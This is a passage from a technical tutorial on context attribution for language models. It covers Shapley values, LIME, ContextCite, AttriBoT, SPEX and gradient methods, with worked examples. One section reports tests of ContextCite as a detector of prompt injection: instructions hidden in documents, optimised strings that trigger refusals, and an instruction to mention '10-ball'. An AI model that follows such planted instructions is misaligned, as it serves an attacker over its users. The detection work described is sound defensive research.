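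The scores were also unstable. In one question, removing a single supposedly unimportant word moved "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important.

These were small models trained for one task, so the numbers don't carry over to current language models, but the underlying problem does. We learn little from a model's probability on a prompt with words missing if the model never had to be accurate on such prompts. A word may get a low score because the model guesses confidently without it, or a high score because removing it left a prompt the model handles poorly. Feng and colleagues reduced the problem by fine-tuning the models to be uncertain about reduced inputs. The average reduced question grew to 5 words, and accuracy didn't suffer. But fine-tuning changes the model, so it is rarely an option for someone who wants to explain the model they already have.

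### Two sentences that share the credit

Leave-one-out has a problem even when the method of removing text is perfect. Suppose we ask a model which platform Anna's train leaves from, and score it 1 if it answers "4" and 0 otherwise.

In one prompt, two sentences each state that the train leaves from platform 4, so either is enough to identify the platform. Another prompt contains "Anna's train leaves from the same platform as Ben's" and "Ben's train leaves from platform 4", so the model needs both to identify Anna's platform.

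| Prompt | Neither | Only one | Both | Leave-one-out | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| The model needs both | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

The two sentences together raise the score from 0 to 1 in both prompts, but their leave-one-out scores add up to 0 in one case and 2 in the other. Game theorists know the second case well. *The Shapley Value*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, describes a group that earns 1 only if every member takes part. Each member's marginal contribution is 1, so the group doesn't earn enough to pay all its members that amount.

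The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution in the early 1950s. His method starts with no members, adds them one at a time in some order, and credits each with the change when it joins. It then averages each member's credit over all possible orders. With two sentences, if either is enough, whichever comes first gets 1 and the other gets 0. If the model needs both, whichever comes last gets 1 and the other gets 0. Each sentence comes first in half of the orders and last in the other half, so each averages 1/2 in both cases.

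The drawback is that the Shapley values are identical for two prompts that work in opposite ways. To remove the platform number from the model's answers, a developer has to delete both sentences in one prompt but only one in the other. Leave-one-out scores differ between the two prompts and take little extra computation, so both kinds of score are worth computing.

### The formula and a case by hand

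Let $v(S)$ be the score when only the sources in the set $S$ remain in the prompt. The order in which we add sources has nothing to do with their place in the text; each goes back where it came from. With $d$ sources there are $d!$ orders. Source $i$ joins exactly the set $S$ whenever the members of $S$ come before it, in any order, and the remaining $d - |S| - 1$ sources come after it, in any order. That happens in $|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!$ orders, so the average is

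$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Suppose a prompt has three sentences, A, B and C. A gives the platform for Ben's train. B and C both state that Anna's train leaves from the same platform as Ben's. The model answers correctly if the prompt includes A and at least one of the other two.

| Order of adding | Sentence that produces the answer |
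|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A gets 4/6, and B and C get 1/6 each. The formula gives the same values. For A, the sets {B} and {C} have weight 1/6 each and {B, C} has weight 1/3, which add up to 2/3.

If we treat B and C as one source because they repeat each other, the prompt has two sources that are both necessary for the output, and each gets a Shapley value of 1/2. A's value falls from 2/3 to 1/2, although neither the prompt nor the model has changed. Shapley values therefore depend on how we divide the text.

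### What the axioms guarantee

The usual argument for Shapley values is that no other method has all four of these properties:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the difference between the score with all the sources and the score with none. This is completeness, with the empty prompt as the baseline.
- Dummy: a source that never changes the score, whatever else is present, gets zero.
- Symmetry: two sources that always have the same effect get the same value.
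- Linearity: if the score is the sum of two other scores, each source's value is the sum of its values for those two.

The proof in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) starts from simple games whose value is 1 if a certain group is complete and 0 otherwise. Parts outside the group are dummies and get 0. The members are symmetric, so by efficiency each gets an equal share of the 1. Any other game is a weighted sum of these games, so linearity determines its values. The train example is the game for {A, B} plus the game for {A, C} minus the game for {A, B, C}, which is subtracted to avoid counting the full prompt twice. The values can therefore be calculated without listing the orders. A gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and B gets 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

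The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Because Shapley values are linear, we can compute the Shapley value of a part of the prompt for each answer token, then add these up to get its value for the whole answer.

The axioms don't guarantee that the values will help with a particular decision. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) considers a model whose output is the product of independent inputs, each averaging zero. Every input gets the same share. If the inputs are 1, 2 and 10, the output is 20 and each gets 6.67. These values satisfy all the axioms, but we can't use them to decide which input to change.

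The axioms also don't determine $v$. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue that this makes the uniqueness result meaningless in practice, because each way of removing inputs defines a different game with its own unique solution. Some ways give credit to inputs that the model ignores. They trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten measurements, of which it used only three. The other seven got non-zero values when they removed measurements by averaging over patients who shared the remaining ones, but zero when they replaced the removed measurements with fixed baseline values.

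The same thing can happen with text. Suppose that a prompt mentions "Paris, France" and that a model asked for the country uses only the word "France". If we delete words to measure their effect, "France" gets a credit of 1 and "Paris" gets 0. If another model instead fills the gaps based on the remaining words, it will restore "France" whenever "Paris" is present and "France" is missing. Either word is then enough for the correct answer, so each gets 1/2. The credit for "Paris" comes from the filler, since the model we are explaining never used that word. This is a serious drawback of fluent replacements, so it is worth checking the result with a fixed replacement when we want to know whether a model relied on a particular word.

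The scale of the score also matters. Because Shapley values average over many partial prompts, even switching from probability to log-probability can affect the attribution. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) compared Shapley values for probabilities, log-odds and yes-or-no decisions from the same simple statistical models. Switching between these outputs sometimes changed which input appeared to matter most, and even whether an input appeared to raise or lower the output.

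### Sampling orders, LIME and KernelSHAP

Computing exact Shapley values requires running the model on every subset of the sources. For 20 sources, that is about a million runs, so in practice people estimate the values.

We can draw orders at random. For each order, we start with an empty prompt, put the sources back one at a time, and record each change in the score. With 20 sources and 100 orders, this takes about 1,900 runs if we compute the empty and full prompts only once. The changes in each order add up to the full difference, so the estimates always satisfy efficiency, but they are still noisy. In the either-or example, each order gives a sentence 0 or 1, so after 100 random orders the estimate of 1/2 has a standard error of 0.05.

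Another approach is to fit a surrogate model. LIME runs the language model on many partial prompts and fits a linear formula to the scores:

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if source $i$ is present and 0 if it isn't. The coefficients $\phi_i$ are the attribution scores. LIME gives more weight to partial prompts that are close to the original. In a version for sentences by Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, a prompt that keeps 14 of its 15 sentences has a weight of 0.98, one that keeps 8 has a weight of 0.31, and one that keeps a single sentence has almost none. If we narrowed the weighting until only the full prompt and those with one missing sentence counted, the coefficients would be the leave-one-out scores.

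Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, found the weights that produce Shapley values instead. Their method, KernelSHAP, gives a prompt that keeps $k$ of its $d$ sources the weight

$$\pi(k) = \frac{d - 1}{\binom{d}{k}\, k\, (d - k)}$$

With four sources, prompts that keep one or three of them have weight 0.25, and prompts that keep two have weight 0.125. The empty and full prompts have infinite weight, so the formula must match the model exactly on those two prompts. For the three train sentences, all the finite weights are equal, so ordinary least squares with those two constraints gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, as expected.

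The regression uses each run to estimate all the values at once, and Lundberg and Lee report that it needs fewer runs than random orders for similar accuracy. An earlier paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), found the same on decision trees with 10 and 100 inputs. But KernelSHAP gives a lot of weight to nearly empty prompts, which are the most likely to be nonsense. LIME mostly avoids them, but its scores aren't guaranteed to add up to the difference we want to explain.

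Either approach soon takes a lot of computation when each token is a source. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) samples $2p + 1$ subsets for a prompt of $p$ tokens, so a 50-token prompt takes 101 runs, out of about $10^{15}$ possible subsets. Methods that assume only a few sources matter, or that model the interactions between sources, can estimate attributions better from a small number of runs.

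### When the provider returns only text

Everything so far requires the log-probability of a chosen answer. Mindful Modeler lists GPT-5 and Claude among the models whose providers don't return log-probabilities.

The most direct substitute is to generate several answers with and without a source and compare how often a checkable target appears, such as "the answer names platform 4". The result is easy to interpret, but the method is slow. If the target appears about half the time, 20 answers per prompt give a difference with a standard error of 0.16. Reducing that to 0.05 takes 200 answers per prompt. With ten sources, that is 2,200 answers, 200 for the full prompt and 200 for each version with one source removed.

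Similarity scores like those of Monteiro Paes and colleagues get some information from a single answer. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) uses a similarity score that counts shared words and gives more weight to rare ones. It would therefore rate "The train leaves from platform 4" and "The train does not leave from platform 4" as quite similar. The method tests every version of the prompt with one token missing, plus a random sample of other partial prompts. A token's score is the average similarity when the token is present minus the average when it is absent.

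Despite its name, TokenSHAP doesn't estimate Shapley values, because it gives every subset the same weight. If we apply it to all eight subsets of the train sentences, A gets 0.75 and B and C get 0.25 each, which add up to 1.25 rather than 1. Game theorists call these Banzhaf values. Rescaling them to add up to 1 gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which still differ from the Shapley values. If the sample contains only the prompts with one token missing, TokenSHAP ranks the tokens in the same order as leave-one-out, so it has the same trouble with duplicates.

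Horovicz and Goldshmidt report that extra random subsets improved accuracy only when they sampled at least 40% of all subsets. For a 20-token prompt, that would mean generating about 419,000 answers. They also inserted random words into prompts to test whether the method would give the inserted words low scores. The original words scored 0.033 higher than the inserted ones on average. But random scores, which should show no difference, differed by 0.017, so much of the apparent success could be noise.

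Part of the noise comes from the choice of subsets and part from the model, which can answer the same prompt differently each time. Sending the unchanged prompt ten times and comparing the answers measures the model's part. If their average similarity is 0.8, a similarity of 0.78 after an ablation is no evidence that the removed text mattered. Setting the temperature to zero, where the provider allows it, removes most of this variation, but it also hides small effects unless they change the most likely wording.

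Using text alone may make attributions only modestly worse if the similarity measure is good. Rezaee and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write short biographies from lists of facts, and ran LIME once with log-probabilities and once with BERTScore, which matches words by their meaning in context. To test the scores, they generated a new biography from only the selected facts and another from only the rest, then compared how well each supported the original sentence. The gap in support was 0.149 with log-probabilities and 0.131 with BERTScore. Leave-one-out with log-probabilities reached 0.123 using a small fraction of LIME's runs.

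LIME needed up to 1,000 calls to the target model for each prompt, but Rezaee and colleagues' own method, published in August 2026, needs none once it is trained. Training starts by collecting 20,000 prompts and answers from the target model. A small network then learns to give a score, called energy, that is low for genuine pairs and high for mismatched ones, such as a prompt with a person's answer or with part of an answer to something else. A second network learns to select a few prompt sentences that have low energy when paired with a chosen sentence of the answer, while the remaining sentences have high energy. Collecting the training data takes as many calls as running LIME on 20 prompts at 1,000 calls each.

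On the biography test, the new method's gap was 0.108 for Llama and 0.228 for Gemma 2 9B, slightly below text-only LIME's 0.131 and 0.250. Asking the target model which sentences it used gave a smaller gap for Llama (0.066) but a larger one for Gemma (0.289), so the paper's claim that the new method beats this baseline holds only for Llama. When the test used log-probabilities instead, the new method's gap for Llama was 0.124, compared with 0.421 for text-only LIME and 0.725 for plain string matching.

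The larger concern is that the selecting network never removes anything from the prompt it is explaining. Its scores reflect what it has learned about which prompt sentences usually go with which answer sentences, so Rezaee and colleagues describe the method as observational rather than causal. The method could screen thousands of ordinary prompts with little compute. But if a model's answer depended on something unusual, such as a stray instruction in a retrieved document, the method would probably point to the sentence that normally explains such an answer. Deleting a sentence and rerunning the model is still a better way to check whether that sentence affected the answer.

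## Attributing over long prompts with few model calls

Leave-one-out takes one run per source, which is practical for 20 sentences but not for a long document. TyDi QA, a public question-answering dataset, pairs each question with an entire Wikipedia article. In the sample that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used, the articles averaged 166 sentences and the longest had 872. Every run also reads nearly the whole article, so the total computation grows with the square of the article's length. The number of subsets of sentences grows much faster. An article of 166 sentences has about $10^{50}$ subsets, so we can only try a tiny fraction of them.

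### Fitting a sparse surrogate model

ContextCite gets its scores from a few dozen random ablations. It works as follows:

1. Generate the answer once and split the context into sentences.
2. Toss a coin for each sentence to decide whether it stays, and join the remaining sentences into a shortened context. Repeat this to get, say, 32 shortened contexts.
3. Run the model on each shortened context, followed by the original answer, and record the probability $p$ of the statement to explain.
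4. Convert each probability to log-odds, $y = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$.
5. Fit a sparse linear model that predicts the log-odds from the list of sentences present.
6. Use the weight of each sentence as its attribution score.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues call the log-odds the logit of the probability, which is different from the logits the model outputs. Converting probabilities to log-odds helps because a linear formula can predict an impossible probability such as 1.3, whereas log-odds can take any value. A probability of 0.9 becomes 2.2, and 0.001 becomes −6.9.

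The fitting method is LASSO, a standard form of regression that minimises

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i - b - w \cdot v_i\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

Here $n$ is the number of ablations, $v_i$ is a list of ones and zeros showing which sentences ablation $i$ kept, $w_j$ is the weight of sentence $j$, $b$ is a constant, and $\lambda$ is 0.01. The first term is small when the predictions are close to the measurements. The second term grows with the size of the weights, so a sentence gets a weight of exactly zero unless a nonzero weight improves the predictions enough to outweigh the increase in this term.

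A weight of 2 means that including the sentence raises the log-odds of the statement by about 2 on average, which multiplies its odds by about 7. Weights vary a lot. The top sentence for one statement in a news summary had a weight of 34. When Llama-3-8B was asked which party the Australian politician Robert Askin represented, no sentence had a weight above 0.04, probably because the model could answer without the article.

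We can use the same ablations to explain every statement in an answer, because each run gives a probability for every token of the answer. We only have to repeat the regression for each statement.

The procedure is close to LIME, except that it gives every ablation the same weight instead of favouring those near the full prompt. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried KernelSHAP's weights in the regression. Equal weights were better at identifying influential sentences, especially with few ablations.

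### Why 32 runs can be enough for 98 sentences

One example in the paper is a question about the weather in Antarctica, with a context of 98 sentences and only 32 ablations. Ordinary regression can't work there, because infinitely many sets of 98 weights would fit the 32 measurements perfectly.

The problem becomes solvable if nearly all the weights are zero. Suppose a single sentence matters, and the statement is likely whenever that sentence is present. Each sentence is randomly kept or removed in each ablation, so we look for the one whose presence and absence match the rises and falls in the log-odds. An irrelevant sentence has a 50% chance of matching in any one ablation. After 10 ablations we expect about 0.1 false matches among the other 97 sentences, and after 32 a false match is practically impossible. If the context had twice as many sentences, one more ablation would keep the risk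 the same.

When several sentences matter and the measurements are noisy, the number of ablations needed is proportional to $k \log d$, where $k$ is the number of sentences that matter and $d$ is the total. This number therefore depends much more on how many sentences the model used than on how many the prompt contains.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked this assumption on news summaries and on questions answered from Wikipedia. They counted a sentence as relevant if removing it alone changed the statement's probability by a factor of at least two. Usually only a few sentences were relevant by this measure, but it misses sentences that repeat each other. In the Antarctica example, two sentences accounted for most of the effect. Removing both changed the log-odds by about the sum of their separate effects, so a linear formula fit well.

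When Cohen-Wang and colleagues used single words as sources instead of sentences, the linear model predicted the effects of ablations less accurately. They suggest this may be because a statement depends on many words at once, or because words depend on each other more than sentences do.

### Top-k drop and the linear datamodeling score

To compare ContextCite with other methods, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used two measures, both of which require further ablations. The top-k drop is the fall in the answer's log-probability when we remove the $k$ highest-scoring sources together:

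$$\text{top-}k\text{ drop} = \log p(Y \mid X) - \log p(Y \mid X \text{ without the top } k \text{ sources})$$

Suppose an answer has a log-probability of −4. One method scores sentences 1 and 2 highest, and removing them lowers the log-probability to −16. Another method scores sentences 1 and 3 highest, and removing those lowers it to −11. The top-2 drops are 12 and 7, so the first method found the more influential pair.

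The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, tests all the scores at once. We draw random ablations, add up the scores of the sources that each one keeps, and compare the ranking of these sums with the ranking of the measured probabilities. For example, three sentences might have scores of 6, 3 and 1:

| Sentences kept | Sum of scores | Measured probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 9 | 0.60 |
| 1 and 3 | 7 | 0.70 |
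| 2 and 3 | 4 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.02 |

The sums put the first two ablations in the wrong order and the other two in the right places. The Spearman correlation between the rankings, and therefore the LDS, is 0.8. Doubling every score wouldn't change the LDS, because only the order counts.

The main comparison used Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: TyDi QA (question answering from one Wikipedia article), HotpotQA (question answering that combines several documents), and CNN DailyMail (news summarisation). The other methods were leave-one-out, average attention weights, gradient size, and the similarity in meaning between each sentence and the statement.

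ContextCite with 32 ablations matched or beat all of them on both measures, and more ablations improved its results further. It also did well in a smaller test on Llama-3-70B. Average attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

No method can score higher than leave-one-out on the top-1 drop, because leave-one-out measures that drop for every sentence. ContextCite's advantage on this metric is that it needs fewer runs. For larger $k$, it can also find sets of sentences whose removal causes a larger drop, because its runs remove several sentences at once.

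### Shortening contexts and detecting injected instructions

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the scores to have the model check an answer against its top sources, and also to shorten the context. The model first answered a question from the full context, then answered it again using only the sentences that ContextCite scored highest for the first answer. This improved Llama-3-8B's answers on HotpotQA and Natural Questions.

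The improvement is surprising, because the selected sentences are the ones that produced the first answer, even when it was wrong. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes finds the right sentences but misreads them because the rest of the context is distracting. Shortening the context helps with that kind of error, but not when the model relied on the wrong sentences.

They also tested whether ContextCite could detect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a document that the model will read. The injected instruction was the top source more than 95% of the time, but the rate varied between attacks:

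| Attack | Model | Cases | Top source | Among the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions written by hand | Phi-3-mini | 20 | 90% | 100% |
| Short strings optimised to cause a refusal | Phi-3-mini | 22 | 85% | 85% |
| Instructions wrapped in optimised text | Llama-3-8B | 91 | 99% | 100% |

The overall figure mostly reflects the last attack, which supplied 91 of the 133 cases. The table includes only the optimised attacks that worked. For the short strings, 22 of 1,000 attempts worked.

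In one of the misses, the injected instruction was to mention 10-ball, a form of pool, in an answer about a pool player. The model added the mention to an otherwise ordinary answer, so most of the answer still depended on the article. Attributing only the term "10-ball" might have found the instruction.

In another case, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about a town in New York. ContextCite's top source was a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire outside the United Nations. The model refused even without the attack, so ContextCite probably found the real cause, although the test counted this as a miss.

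### When any one of three sentences is enough

Suppose three sentences in a prompt all state that Anna's train leaves from platform 4, and the score is 1 if the model answers "4" and 0 otherwise. The score is then 1 unless all three sentences are missing. As with two copies, leave-one-out gives each sentence an attribution of zero.

A linear model fitted to all eight subsets, weighting the subsets equally and with no penalty, gives each sentence a weight of 1/4. Sentence A's weight is the average score when A is present minus the average when it is absent. The score is always 1 when A is present. It averages 3/4 when A is absent, because it is 1 in three of the four subsets of B and C.

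The Shapley value of each sentence is 1/3, because each comes first in a third of the orders.

Both numbers average the effect of adding A, but they weight the cases differently:

| Already present | Effect of adding A | Weight in the linear model | Weight in the Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither B nor C | 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| B | 0 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| C | 0 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| B and C | 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

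The linear model counts every subset of the other sentences equally, so its weights are the Banzhaf values that TokenSHAP also estimates. The Shapley value instead gives each subset size the same total weight. As a result, the Shapley values add up to the full effect of 1, while the linear model's weights add up to 3/4.

The gap widens with more copies. With ten sentences that each suffice, the Shapley values are 1/10 and the linear weights are 1/512, because a random half of the context almost always contains at least one copy. LASSO lowers the weights further. With many ablations and $\lambda$ at 0.01, the penalty subtracts up to 0.04 from each weight in this example, so each weight is 0.21 with three copies and zero with six. On the log-odds scale that ContextCite uses, effects are often much larger than 1 and the penalty matters less, but repeated sentences dilute the weights just as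 much.

### Making leave-one-out cheaper

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, kept leave-one-out and looked for ways to compute it faster. They found three main shortcuts.

One way to save computation is to reuse keys and values from an earlier run. A language model processes text from left to right, so the keys and values at each position depend only on the text up to that position. If we remove sentence 60 of 100, those for the first 59 sentences stay the same, and we can load them from a cache. Over 100 runs that each remove one sentence, this reduces the number of sentences the model processes from 9,900 to 4,950. The theoretical speedup is therefore about 2, and Liu and colleagues measured 1.6. The scores stay the same apart from tiny numerical errors.

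Another shortcut is to search from coarse to fine, as Monteiro Paes and colleagues do. Liu and colleagues score whole paragraphs first, drop the low-scoring ones from the prompt, and then remove single sentences from what is left. If 100 sentences form ten equal paragraphs and we keep two, the first stage takes 10 runs of 90 sentences and the second takes 20 runs of 19. The model processes 1,280 sentences in total, about an eighth of the 9,900 it would process if we removed each sentence from the full prompt in turn. This approach works if a paragraph's effect is close to the sum of its sentences' effects. On HotpotQA with Llama 3.1 70B, the correlation between the two was 0.97.

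The last shortcut is to have the large model write the answer, then use a smaller model from the same family to compute how much less likely that answer becomes when each sentence is removed. Scores from an 8B model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70B model, and scores from a 1B model had a correlation of 0.88. These scores measure each sentence's effect on the small model, not the large one. A safer version uses the small model only to discard unimportant sentences, then scores the rest with the large model.

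Together, the shortcuts made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster, so attributing an answer took about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate it. Liu and colleagues judged each method by how highly it ranked the sources whose exact leave-one-out scores were exceptionally large. On this test, AttriBoT matched ContextCite's accuracy with far less computation.

But the test uses leave-one-out scores as the ground truth, which puts ContextCite at a disadvantage. If any one of three sentences is enough to produce the output, leave-one-out gives each a score of zero, while ContextCite gives each about 1/4. The test counts ContextCite's scores as errors, although they are more informative than the zeros.

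Trinh and colleagues make a similar point about top-k drop and LDS. The top-1 drop measures nearly the same thing as leave-one-out, and LDS measures what ContextCite's regression tries to predict, so each measure favours the method built like it. Their results on TyDi QA also depend heavily on the model:

| Method | Top-1 drop, Llama 3 8B | LDS, Llama 3 8B | Top-1 drop, Qwen3 8B | LDS, Qwen3 8B |
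|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 64.2 | 0.97 | 61.7 | 0.96 |
| AttriBoT | 38.9 | 0.88 | 99.8 | 0.94 |

Exact leave-one-out would have the largest possible top-1 drop on both models. AttriBoT's low figure on Llama therefore suggests that its approximations often missed the most influential sentence.

Speeding up leave-one-out doesn't fix its main weakness, which is duplicate text in the prompt. Liu and colleagues strongly recommend removing duplicates before running it. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) compared leave-one-out with sampled Shapley values for choosing which parts of a context to keep. Leave-one-out was faster but less robust, because retrieval systems don't always filter out paraphrased duplicates.

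AttriBoT's shortcuts also have no guarantee of accuracy. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* offers one under an extra assumption. Its method gradually reduces the attention that sources can receive until they are fully removed. One backward pass gives the rate at which the score changes for every source, and derivatives in random directions help estimate how those rates change on the way to full removal. If the higher-order terms shrink fast enough, the number of model calls needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. Halving the permitted error roughly doubles the number of calls. Each call takes more compute than an ordinary run, and the only experiment used 12 passages and a model with about a billion parameters. At that size, removing the passages one by one may well be faster.

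### Words that matter only in combination

All the methods so far give each source a single number. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use the review "Her acting never fails to impress" to show what this leaves out. Suppose a classifier scores the review +1 if it seems positive and −1 if it seems negative, with these invented results:

| Words present | Score |
|---|---|
| "never" and "fails" | +1 |
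| "never" | −1 |
| "fails" | −1 |
| neither | +1 |

Adding "never" lowers the score by 2 if "fails" is absent and raises it by 2 if "fails" is present, so its average effect is zero. The same is true of "fails". A linear surrogate model and Shapley values would both give each word a score of zero, although together the words determine the result. In Kang and colleagues' example, single-word methods gave both words positive scores, even though "fails" is a negative word.

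An interaction is the part of the effect that belongs to a group of sources and that no sum of single effects can reproduce. To separate these parts, Kang and colleagues write the score as a Fourier sum over all groups of sources:

$$f(S) = \sum_T F(T)\,(-1)^{|S \cap T|}$$

where $S$ is the set of sources present. Each group $T$ has a coefficient $F(T)$, which we add if an even number of its members are present and subtract if the number is odd. In the review, the pair "never" and "fails" has a coefficient of 1 and every other group has zero. A linear surrogate model keeps only the constant and the terms for single sources, so it misses the pair entirely.

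A prompt with 1,000 sources has about 8 trillion groups of five, too many to try each one. Earlier methods tried every group up to a given size, so they could handle only about 20 sources. SPEX avoids this search by assuming that only a few coefficients are large and that those few involve small groups.

SPEX chooses its ablations in a pattern that sums the coefficients into 256 totals. Since few coefficients are large, many totals contain only one large coefficient. To identify the group of sources that coefficient belongs to, SPEX repeats the runs with some sources flipped, removing those that were present and restoring those that were absent. This reverses the coefficient's sign if its group contains an odd number of flipped sources.

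When a large coefficient belongs to just one of eight sources, three rounds of flipping identify that source. We number the sources 0 to 7 in binary and flip all those with a 1 in the first digit, then those with a 1 in the second, then those with a 1 in the third. If the coefficient's sign reverses only in the first and third rounds, the source's number is 101, or 5. Ten rounds identify one source among 1,024.

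Groups of several sources need more rounds, and the measurements contain noise, so SPEX takes its flips from an error-correcting code, the kind used to send messages over unreliable channels. When SPEX identifies a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from the totals. This often leaves another coefficient alone in its total. SPEX repeats the process until it can't identify any more coefficients.

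Kang and colleagues' settings require about $3 \times 256 \times 5 \times \log_2 n$ runs for $n$ sources, or roughly 38,000 for 1,000 sources. That is far fewer than 8 trillion groups, but about a thousand times as many as ContextCite's 32 runs.

On film reviews and two question-answering datasets, SPEX improved on the accuracy of single-source methods by up to 20%, measured by $R^2$, the share of the variation between random ablations that a surrogate model predicts. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found was between exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

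*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the annotations are a flat list, so agreement with them doesn't confirm that the model combined the sentences as SPEX describes. The annotations also record what people considered relevant, so they test plausibility. The $R^2$ results are better evidence that the interactions are real.

Kang and colleagues also tried SPEX on an altered trolley problem, in which the trolley heads away from the five people. They asked GPT-4o mini whether it is true that you should not pull the lever, and it wrongly answered "false" 92% of the time. Shapley values attributed the error mainly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. That seems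 likely, and we could test it by rewording the puzzle without those four words.

### Using the hierarchy of interactions

Tens of thousands of runs are too many for most large models. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number by using another regularity. When a group of sources has a large coefficient, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. To check this, the researchers listed the groups with the largest coefficients for each input, removed one source at a time from each group, and checked whether the smaller group was also listed. On average, more than 80% of the smaller groups were listed in 20 samples from sentiment analysis and image captioning.

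ProxySPEX starts with random ablations, as ContextCite does, but fits gradient-boosted trees instead of a linear formula. Each tree might branch on whether sentence 4 is present and, if so, on whether sentence 9 is, so its prediction can depend on combinations of sentences. Each new tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. ProxySPEX then converts the trees exactly into Fourier coefficients and keeps the largest. About 200 were enough in the tests.

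Trees suit hierarchical interactions because they are built one split at a time. If sentence 4 has some effect alone, a tree will probably split on it early, and a later split can then capture how that effect depends on sentence 9. The method is poorly suited to the invented scores for "never fails" because neither word has an average effect, so splitting on either one first doesn't improve the fit. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that boosted trees do worse when the interactions aren't hierarchical.

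On real data, ProxySPEX matched SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth of the runs. Given the same ablations, its $R^2$ was about 15% to 25% higher than that of LASSO, the regression ContextCite uses, and it kept improving with more ablations after LASSO had stopped. Removing the sources ProxySPEX selected also changed the output over 20% more than removing those selected by single-source methods.

ProxySPEX still needs many runs. Butler and colleagues used between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ ablations, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 sentences, compared with 101 runs for leave-one-out. This makes ProxySPEX hard to justify as a default, especially if a few sentences account for the answer independently.

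Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest setting aside a few ablations when fitting ContextCite and testing how well the weights predict them. This test takes few model calls and can show whether ProxySPEX is worth running. In the example with three sentences that each suffice, the best linear model has an $R^2$ of only 0.43, and for "never fails" it is zero. If the weights predict the held-out ablations well, one score per source is probably adequate. If the predictions are poor even with more ablations, the sources probably interact, and we can group any duplicates and then run ProxySPEX on the sentences that remain.

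## Computing attributions from gradients and relevance propagation

ContextCite runs the model about 32 times to attribute an answer, and methods that detect interactions need thousands of runs. If we have access to the network's weights, we can score every token in the prompt with one forward pass and one backward pass, without removing any of them. Some of these scores measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the embeddings, and others divide the output among the parts of the network by fixed rules.

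### Gradient norm and gradient times input

A backward pass gives each token $t$ a vector $g_t$, the gradient of the score function with respect to the token's embedding $x_t$. This vector is as long as the embedding, so we have to reduce it to one number. The two simplest ways are

$$\text{gradient norm} = \lVert g_t \rVert, \qquad \text{gradient times input} = g_t \cdot x_t$$

Suppose a token's embedding has two numbers, 2 and −1, and the gradient is 0.5 for the first and 1 for the second. The gradient norm is $\sqrt{0.25 + 1}$, or about 1.12. Gradient times input is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 1 = 0. The token appears important by the first measure but irrelevant by the second because the two measures estimate the effects of different changes.

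Liu and colleagues prove in their work on Jacobian Scopes that the gradient norm gives the largest effect a small nudge to the embedding can have. If we move the embedding by 0.01 in any direction, the score changes by at most about 0.011. The nudge that achieves this turns (2, −1) into roughly (2.004, −0.991). No word has that embedding, because a vocabulary is a finite set of separate points. The gradient norm therefore describes a change that no edit to the text can produce, and it is useful only to the extent that tokens sensitive to such nudges are also sensitive to real edits. It is also never negative, so it can't distinguish a token that supports the output from one that opposes it.

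Gradient times input estimates the effect of a larger change. If we replace the token's embedding with zeros, the linear approximation predicts that the score function will fall by $g_t \cdot x_t$. This is a quick estimate of the leave-one-out score when a zero vector replaces the removed token. To estimate the effect of replacing "Mondays" with "Sundays", we could use $g_t \cdot (x_\text{Mondays} - x_\text{Sundays})$ instead. Both estimates rely on the linear approximation holding between the original embedding and its replacement, which may be far apart.

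The name "gradient times input" refers to more than one calculation. Arras and colleagues compute the dot product above, but Liu and colleagues multiply the two vectors number by number and take the length of the result. In our example, the resulting vector is (1, −1), so the score is 1.41 instead of the dot product's 0. It therefore helps to check which version a software library computes.

### When the slope is zero

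Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how the linear approximation fails with a network that has a single input:

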